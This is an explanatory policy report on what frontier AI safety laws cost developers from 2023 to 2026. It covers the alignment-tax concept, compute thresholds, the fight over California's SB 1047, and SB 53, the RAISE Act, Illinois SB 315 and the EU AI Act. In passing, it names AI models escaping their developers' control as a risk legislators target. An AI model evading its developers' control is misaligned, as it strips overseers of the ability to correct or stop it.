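# What frontier AI safety regulation cost developers, 2023 to 2026

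## What a safety cost is, and which developers the laws cover

Frontier AI safety regulation requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to assess and limit the risk that those models contribute to a catastrophe. Legislators have mainly worried about help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. The European Union enacted the first such rules in June 2024 as part of its AI Act. California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

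The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found that under all of them, the developer adopts a written safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses its models for dangerous capabilities, and acts to reduce the risks it finds. The US federal government has opposed the state laws because it fears that overregulation will discourage AI development. Any estimate of the laws' cost to developers depends on which losses count as costs and what the developers would have done without the laws.

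### Money, delay and lost performance

A safety cost is what a developer gives up to meet a safety requirement. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, used a similar idea before any of these laws passed. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry defines an alignment tax (or safety tax) as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. "Tax" here refers to that burden, not to a payment to a government.

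Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the burden into development, time-to-deployment and performance taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). He was writing about training models to follow instructions and avoid harm, but his division also fits the laws, which deal mostly with testing, documents and reports.

Development taxes are costs in money and staff, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. Under a safety law, they also include the cost of evaluators, lawyers and auditors. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. He added that most of this cost did not depend on the model's size. A fixed cost like this is a greater burden on a small company than on a large one.

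Delay is the calendar time between having a trained model and being able to release it. OpenAI's alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, and by the time of the essay Leike thought three months would be enough, because his team could reuse its code and data. Each extra day loses the developer revenue if customers are ready to pay for the model as it is. A legal duty causes delay only where the developer would otherwise have released the model sooner. SB 53, for instance, requires a report on each new frontier model before or at release, so a company whose report is ready on launch day loses no time.

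The performance tax is the hardest to measure. Leike proposed counting the extra computing power that an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the developer must run the aligned model twice and keep the better answer, computing doubles and the tax is 100 percent. The tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That comparison left out content restrictions, though, and those can drive customers away. Leike gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was adopted less than either, although he cautioned that the products differed in other ways. The state laws do not prescribe how often a model must refuse a request. The developer chooses its own safeguards, writes them into its framework and must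 then apply them, so a loss of performance under those laws comes from the company's own commitments.

Leike also argued that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a large alignment tax unless somebody enforces the same standard on everyone. The same cost therefore harms a developer more when a competitor just below the legal threshold avoids it than when its rivals bear it too.

### Incremental cost and the baseline

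The incremental cost of a law is the developer's safety cost under the law minus its safety cost at the baseline. The baseline is what the developer did, or would have done, without the law.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer already spends $3 million testing whether each new model would help someone make a biological weapon. A legislature then makes the test compulsory and requires a written summary, which takes staff and lawyers another $100,000. The safety cost is now $3.1 million, but the incremental cost is only the $100,000 for the summary, plus the loss of the freedom to stop testing. The size of that loss depends on what the developer would have done later without the law. If, two years on, a tight budget or a less careful rival would have led it to cut the test to $1 million, the incremental cost in that year is $2.1 million, even though the law hasn't changed.

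How much freedom a developer loses depends on how the law is written. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. The developer may still change the framework, for example by dropping a test, if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

Lawmakers thought the baseline was fairly high. The California legislature declared in SB 53 that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to create, use and publish safety frameworks, and the New York State Senate (2026) put nearly the same words into the bill that amended the RAISE Act. Both added that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. The baseline therefore differs between companies, and a developer that had published nothing pays the most and has to change its conduct the most when publication becomes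 compulsory.

The baseline is hard to establish for two reasons. The first is that companies and governments influenced each other. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which largely the same firms, academics and civil society groups helped draft the European rules, the state bills and the voluntary commitments that 20 AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. If a company wrote a safety framework partly because it expected a law to require one, comparing its practice just before and just after the law will understate what regulation cost it, and nobody can observe how much of the voluntary work had that motive.

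The other is overlap. For a company that already reports critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline adds only the cost of reporting faster. If New York had legislated first, most of the cost of setting up a reporting system would be attributed to its law instead. Adding up each law's cost as if the others did not exist would count the same work several times.

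### Thresholds and the companies on either side

All the laws sort developers mainly by the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The threshold is 10^25 FLOPs in the EU and 10^26 in the three states. The higher threshold comes from an executive order on AI that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked on the first day of his second term.

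Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as described in Caputo (2025), *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a model belongs to the top category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have these capabilities until shown otherwise. The Commission's AI Office can exempt a model above this threshold or designate one below it. The classification does not depend on revenue. Lighter duties, on technical documentation and copyright, start at 10^23 operations.

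California, New York and Illinois distinguish frontier developers from large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs). The statute's wording refers to computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that adds a little training to somebody else's model does not appear to qualify by doing so. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a small frontier developer with a rich parent company counts as large. Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Those with less revenue still have to publish basic facts about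 each new model and report critical safety incidents, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains for New York.

SB 1047 would have set its threshold by training cost instead. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and fine-tuned models above 10^25 operations whose extra training cost at least $10 million. An early version of the RAISE Act had a similar cost test and a clause for distilled models, which are small models that learn from a larger model's output. CSIS attributes that clause to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. New York's legislators dropped the clause and adopted California's definitions.

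In a comparison updated in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as developers subject to both the European rules and the state laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York as large developers. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance by other means.

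CSIS inferred that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, a narrower list than METR's. It relied on Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing power went into notable models. As of May 2026, Epoch counted only three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. METR's list is the better guide, because Epoch has to work from public estimates, while the statutes depend on the developer's actual total, including reinforcement learning, and cover training runs that have only begun. Google and Anthropic could therefore be covered even if there is no public figure for their models.

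Epoch's count is more useful for models between the EU and state thresholds. Developers of those fifteen or so models have the full set of EU duties if they offer the models in the EU, but the models create no duties under the state laws. Below 10^25, a developer has no frontier duties anywhere unless the AI Office designates its model. The state laws do not cover businesses that only buy AI tools.

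Critics dispute whether computing power is the right test. Caputo argued in early 2025 that developers were getting more of their gains from "reasoning" methods, which use computing power when the model answers a question, so a threshold based on training would miss some capable models. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom raised a related concern that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones. Counting reinforcement learning partly meets Caputo's objection, because companies use it to train reasoning models, but the total still excludes the computing power used to answer questions. The legislature explained SB 53's narrow test by saying that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it accepted that those companies might need their own law later.

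The set of developers covered can change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make to put the law into practice.

### Where each law stood in December 2026

The laws passed, took effect and became enforceable at different times. For a year, European developers had to comply but the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules. California's law took effect in one step, three months after Newsom signed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the votes.

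New York's act exists in two versions. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers reportedly agreed to changes she wanted, as described in A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. She signed the amended text in March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

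Illinois was quicker. Its legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026 (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*), and the governor signed it on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). However, the act's framework and audit duties start a year after the rest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | Passage | Start of duties | Start of enforcement | Status in December 2026 | Source of dates |
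|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enactment in June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | In force | CSIS, METR |
| California SB 1047 | Legislature in 2024; veto in September 2024 | None | None | Dead | Goodwin, CSIS |
| California SB 53 | Final Senate vote on 13 September 2025; signature on 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | In force | LegiScan, Goodwin |
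| New York RAISE Act | Legislature on 12 June 2025; signature on 19 December 2025; amended text on 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Law, with safety duties still to start; registration open | BillTrack50, Infobae, METR |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature on 29 May 2026; signature on 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028 | Same dates as the duties | Law, not yet in effect | McDermott, Morrison Foerster, METR |

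Only the EU rules and SB 53 had safety duties in force by December 2026, so developers had little direct experience of compliance. The EU duties had applied for about sixteen months, with enforcement possible only in the last four, and California's had applied for eleven.

Developers can start spending on compliance before a law's duties take effect. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and National Law Review was already advising developers to record their computing totals and affiliate revenue and to assign staff to each filing before January. The hours a company spends on this in 2026 are a cost of the RAISE Act, even though the act's safety duties start later.

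California may also tighten its rules. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom published recommendations on 18 November for mandatory independent testing, a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. These recommendations do not bind developers.

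## The view that the laws are a heavy burden, and the fight over SB 1047

Technology companies, investors and trade groups argued most fully that frontier AI rules are a heavy burden when they fought California's SB 1047 in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill that February, and the Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, according to LAist. AI researchers were split. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern neural networks, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

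The opponents worried more about legal risk than about the price of testing. They argued that nobody yet knew how to show that a powerful model was safe, so a developer could not tell in advance whether it had met a legal duty to make it safe. The developer would also be held responsible for what strangers did with altered versions of the model. They expected cautious companies to stop releasing models for anyone to download, which would take free models away from the startups that build on them. Small firms would come under the rules as training runs grew, and some companies would leave California or stop offering their models there. Most of the cost they predicted was lost products and investment, on top of the money and staff time spent on tests and documents.

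### What the final bill required

The two houses of the California Legislature passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) on 28 and 29 August. The bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model became the developer of a new one if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Copies and lesser modifications counted as "covered model derivatives", and many of the original developer's duties extended to them.

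Several duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards, the conditions for a shutdown, and how the tests dealt with later modifications. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. A senior employee had to oversee compliance, and the developer had to review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy.

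Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

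The bill required the developer to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and to keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a serious failure of its controls, to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill also protected employees who reported risks, and required an anonymous internal channel for those reports.

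The bill also required cloud providers that ran large computing clusters to check any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The provider had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and IP addresses, and ask whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to keep these records for seven years and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

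SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that only just met the cost threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Damages, including punitive damages, would have been additional. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a developer to change its conduct, even if no harm had occurred.

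### How the bill changed during 2024

The letters against SB 1047 address different versions of the bill, and some complaints that were right in the spring no longer applied in August. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzed the version of 20 March, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) explained the changes the committee made in June.

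| | March | June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance on common benchmarks | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power | As in June, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models |
| Safety standard | Developer determines before training that it can "reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, or adopts safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
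| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no perjury clause |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | The same division, under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board and an existing agency |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent, then 30 percent, of development cost without labor | Same | 10 percent, then 30 percent, of computing cost, after harm or imminent threat |
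| Source | Senate Judiciary Committee | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | California Legislature |

Nearly all of these changes lowered the cost to developers, but the final version required audits to start two years earlier than the June version had. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, credited Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with many of the August amendments.

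### Vague standards

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected to "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible" requirements and expected the uncertainty itself to make compliance expensive. Its best example was an exemption in the version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection received in June. A developer could avoid most of the duties by giving reasonable assurance, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber pointed out that a company cannot test a model before it exists. The committee agreed that the rule was confusing and removed the exemption. This resolved the contradiction but put every covered model under the full set of duties.

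Meta's objection was harder to fix by amendment. In a June letter to Wiener, Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic had run into the same problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its leaders, including the chief executive, spent months drafting the policy, and that staff found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company called such policies "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

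The bill's supporters answered that reasonable care was nothing new. The anonymous *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes it as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, which ordinary negligence law already requires of everyone. That is a good answer to the charge that legislators had invented a standard, but a weaker answer to Meta, because courts judge reasonable care partly by what other careful people do, and in 2024 only a few companies had relevant practices for a court to consider.

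Under the final text, courts would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a company that matched its most careful competitor would have a good defense but could still be found liable.

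Opponents also said that companies could not tell which models the bill covered. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cited "broad regulatory uncertainty." The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had asked whether the bill's $100 million threshold included researchers' salaries, data, earlier training runs or human feedback, and Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study on the website of the Chamber's foundation, repeated the questions in August. The final text settled most of them by counting only the cost of computing power, at average cloud prices, as reasonably estimated by the developer. It didn't say whether abandoned or preliminary training runs counted.

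### Modified models and open release

Critics objected most to liability, and the amendments did not satisfy them. In a coalition letter of 23 August, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wrote that the changes failed to address most of the bill's core problems, and it listed "Untenable Liability Risks on Developers" first (CCIA, 2024). The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intends harm, because the developer cannot foresee or block every use of its model.

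The bill made developers responsible even for versions of their models that others had modified, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that they could meet that responsibility. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), according to leaked specifications that the committee treated as roughly right. According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning began to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth as much text. Yet the original developer remained responsible until someone else's fine-tuning used nearly a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across that range. Its remedy was to let the state adjust the fine-tuning threshold from 2027.

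The August amendments narrowed developers' exposure by counting harm only if their creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. However, the new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning seems to have opened a gap. The definition of a derivative includes copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out cheaper fine-tuning, which is by far the most common kind. thezvi read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for those versions. A court might have agreed, since the developer's tests had to take account of later modifications, but a company's lawyers could not have been sure.

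Anthropic supported developer liability in principle. It argued in its July letter that a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent a terrorist from using the laptop in an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, so the developer should investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. The argument is strongest for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior, other people can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

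This explains why companies that publish weights objected so strongly. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Sherman argued that liability for scenarios Meta wasn't equipped to prevent would discourage it from keeping its technology open. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, asked for responsibility that was "tailored and proportionate". Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that the bill could also hurt startups, even though it placed no duty on them, if Meta stopped releasing its open-weight models. Many startups use such models because they cannot afford to train their own.

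Opponents also said that developers of open models could never comply with the shutdown duty, because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Earlier drafts were unclear on this point. The June amendments limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controls, and the final text kept that limit. The objection was therefore wrong by August, though the objection about liability still held.

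The effect on open models would probably have been small at first. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them. None of the three models that Epoch AI had counted above 10^26 operations by May 2026 was Meta's. Meta could have kept publishing models of the size it had already released. The bill would have affected decisions about the next, larger generation, which are harder to predict.

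### Small companies and departures from California

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. LAist reported that more than 130 startup founders and Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, warned in a letter that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Encina Advisors repeated Andreessen Horowitz's argument that more and more startups would exceed the bill's threshold as computing power grows.

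Encina overlooks that the bill covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of a run that size could fall below $100 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. The state could change the number of operations by regulation, but only the legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from a yearly inflation adjustment. A startup would have come under the bill by spending more than $100 million on computing for one model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one. Startups had good reason to worry about the March version, which had no minimum cost and included any model that might perform about as well as a very large one.

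SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a well-funded startup with few customers would have had to meet the same audit and protocol requirements as Google if it trained a large enough model. SB 53 later limited its heaviest duties to companies with revenue above a set threshold.

OpenAI, members of Congress and the Chamber's consultants predicted that companies would leave California. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its letter quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Lofgren had warned in her own letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California, citing Meta's decision to withhold some models from Europe. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta told him that the bill threatened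 to make the state unfavorable to AI development, according to ThePrint.

Moving away would not have helped much, because the bill defined a developer by the model it trained and did not mention where the company had its offices. Withholding a model from Californians, the other possibility Lofgren raised, might have avoided some duties but would have meant giving up a very large market. Wiener dismissed the idea of an exodus and replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to a state enforcing rules on weapons risks, which it considered a federal matter, but did not name any test, report or audit as too expensive. It also wrote that its voluntary commitments to the White House "reinforced our existing practices".

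Encina Advisors made the strongest prediction, that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or move. To show what the state could lose, its study cites the $27.4 billion that startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised for AI in 2023, and an industry category that employed 111,259 people in California at an average wage of $215,968. But that category covers most research in engineering and in the physical and life sciences, so many of those workers had nothing to do with AI. The study also calls a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion a 32 percent increase, when it is about 132 percent. It assumes that companies would leave, without estimating how many or what compliance would cost.

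### Anthropic's weighing of costs and benefits

Among the companies the bill would have covered, Anthropic gave the most detailed assessment, and its opinion changed as the text was amended. In July it said it did not support the bill as it stood. It had by then applied its own safety policy to two major product launches, and found this a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model. It expected heavier burdens from provisions outside this "safety core". It wanted the legislature to remove the new state division, fines where no harm had occurred, a uniform pricing rule and the duties on cloud providers, which it said duplicated federal requirements. It also asked for 15 days to report an incident, arguing that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with it.

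The legislature removed the division, the perjury clause and the pricing rule, and limited fines to cases of harm or imminent threat. It kept the cloud duties and the 72-hour deadline. In its second letter, to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. The company concluded that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain, and that compliance was probably feasible for companies like itself.

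Anthropic's remaining doubts were mainly about enforcement. Auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which is a legal question with no settled technical answer, and a state agency would write binding rules for the audits. If this were done badly, the audits could drift away from core safety questions. The Attorney General could still go to court before any harm occurred, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". It thought these burdens would be manageable if the government used its powers judiciously. The bill would also bring benefits, by requiring companies with no safety protocol to adopt one and stopping the others from misleading the public about theirs.

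Anthropic's estimate does not apply to every developer. The company already had a safety policy and people working on it, so its added cost was low, and it stood to gain if the law made its competitors spend as much. A developer that had no protocol in 2024 would have paid more. Still, Anthropic based its view of the burden on using such a policy in real product launches, so that view deserves more weight than the predictions of trade groups and consultants.

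On 19 August 2024, members of Congress from California acknowledged that the amendments to SB 1047 had added flexibility and clarity, but told the Assembly's speaker that the bill's "underlying construct" still had substantial problems (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

### Newsom's veto and the cost of a bill that never took effect

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might also be dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to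 large models even when they performed basic functions.

Only part of Newsom's reasoning concerns burden. He warned of the risk to innovation and mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, a figure that also appears in Encina's study. But his point about small models would support a law that covers more companies. His point about basic functions is closer to the industry's complaint, although the bill's tests applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would not have had to repeat them for each harmless use.

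The bill's compliance cost was zero because none of its duties took effect, but the bill took up the time of executives, lawyers and lobbyists during most of 2024. OpenAI also paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of the regulatory uncertainty, according to unnamed sources in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation*. If the sources were right, this is the only concrete business decision anyone linked to SB 1047 while it was pending. It is weak evidence of a lasting loss, because a company can resume a paused expansion and OpenAI was campaigning against the bill at the time.

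### The same objections to later laws

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on AI regulation, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to fit its findings, according to KQED. The bill gave companies 15 days to report incidents, the deadline Anthropic had asked for in 2024. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025 after considering the lessons of SB 1047, but large business and technology groups still opposed it. OpenAI's complaint about a "patchwork of state laws" became the main argument for federal preemption, and trade groups later supported that argument with an estimate of the savings.

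Meta also objected to the EU's Code of Practice. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He predicted that it would hold back the development and release of frontier models in Europe, as well as European companies that wanted to build products on those models. Sherman had made similar points about unclear standards and open models in 2024. The claim that the Code went further than the law was specific to Europe. If it was correct, a company could avoid the cost of the extra measures by not signing.

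## Two views on which the laws cost little

Many people who follow frontier AI law think current laws cost developers little, despite the industry's fear of a heavy burden, but they disagree about why. On the existing-practice view, the laws cost little because they put into law what the leading companies already do, and the benefit is that no company can quietly stop. On the weak-law view, they cost little because they require little, so they also change little.

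### Laws that write down existing practice

Anthropic gave the clearest version of the existing-practice view when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. Senator Wiener's office cited much the same record in a press release that listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had made voluntary commitments.

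A typical safety framework names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and sets out what the company will do if a model reaches them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites several results that companies published in the first half of 2025 as signs of growing risk. The duties in the frontier laws did not yet apply, so these results also show what companies did without a legal duty.

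In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need safeguards it calls ASL-3. It then required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. In May, it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

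Three of the largest developers were already testing for these dangers and publishing at least some of the results. The cost of that work belongs to the baseline, except for any part the companies did because they expected regulation.

The laws add a penalty for quietly dropping safety practices. Anthropic warned that without SB 53, companies with increasingly powerful models could have growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. Without a law, a developer losing customers to a rival that releases models sooner can drop a slow test and tell nobody. Under SB 53, it risks a fine unless it keeps running the test or publishes the change. A rival of similar size is under the same rule, so keeping the test puts the developer at less of a disadvantage.

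On the existing-practice view, the law therefore costs developers little now but will cost them more later if competition gets fiercer, which is also when it will do the most good.

Newsom set up the working group that wrote the California report around the time he vetoed SB 1047. He asked Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, to lead it jointly with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group took no position on any bill, but it recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", which Anthropic later said SB 53 put into practice.

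An international panel of scientists had described an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early on thin evidence may write useless rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them too late to prevent harm. Bommasani and colleagues responded by proposing rules that produce evidence, so that lawmakers can write better ones later. Developers would publish information about their safety practices, outsiders would evaluate the models, employees who reported problems would have legal protection, and the government would collect reports of harmful incidents.

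Bommasani and colleagues based their argument for starting early on the history of the internet. Its designers built it for a small community of trusted users, though researchers had warned about computer security since the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student lost control of a self-copying program he had released, and it compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet was a commercial network, its basic design was too established to secure easily. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that AI developers have more control over how they release their products than the internet's designers had, so the comparison supports early rules in general more than any particular rule.

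In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for a little over a month, Wiener told a conference in Washington that the law focused on transparency without impeding innovation and would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also said that it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness, and that opposition from companies such as OpenAI showed that it was "actually doing something". Such opposition is weak evidence, because a company may oppose a cheap law for fear that a stricter one will follow.

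The opposition also counts against the claim that SB 53 only wrote down existing practice, since companies that already had safety frameworks should have had little reason to resist it. Yet KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to endorse the bill, and it did so only in the week of the final vote. Bommasani and colleagues also found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency, and that companies revealed too little about their data, safety practices, pre-release tests and the effects of their models after release. By 2025 safety frameworks were common, but it was less common for companies to tell the public in detail how their frameworks worked.

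### Laws that change little

People who hold the weak-law view object that developers write the rules the state judges them by. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but does not say how demanding those frameworks must be. A company that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken the law, but it might have complied if it had promised only two weak tests and run both.

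The legislature also softened SB 53 before passing it. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers:

- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm
- excused false or misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
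- took risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally out of the public documents, and had companies send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead

All these amendments reduced developers' costs or legal risk, and several also reduced what the public could learn. The change on internal models may matter most. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues warned in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, where regulators cannot see them. California will at least receive a summary, but outside researchers won't.

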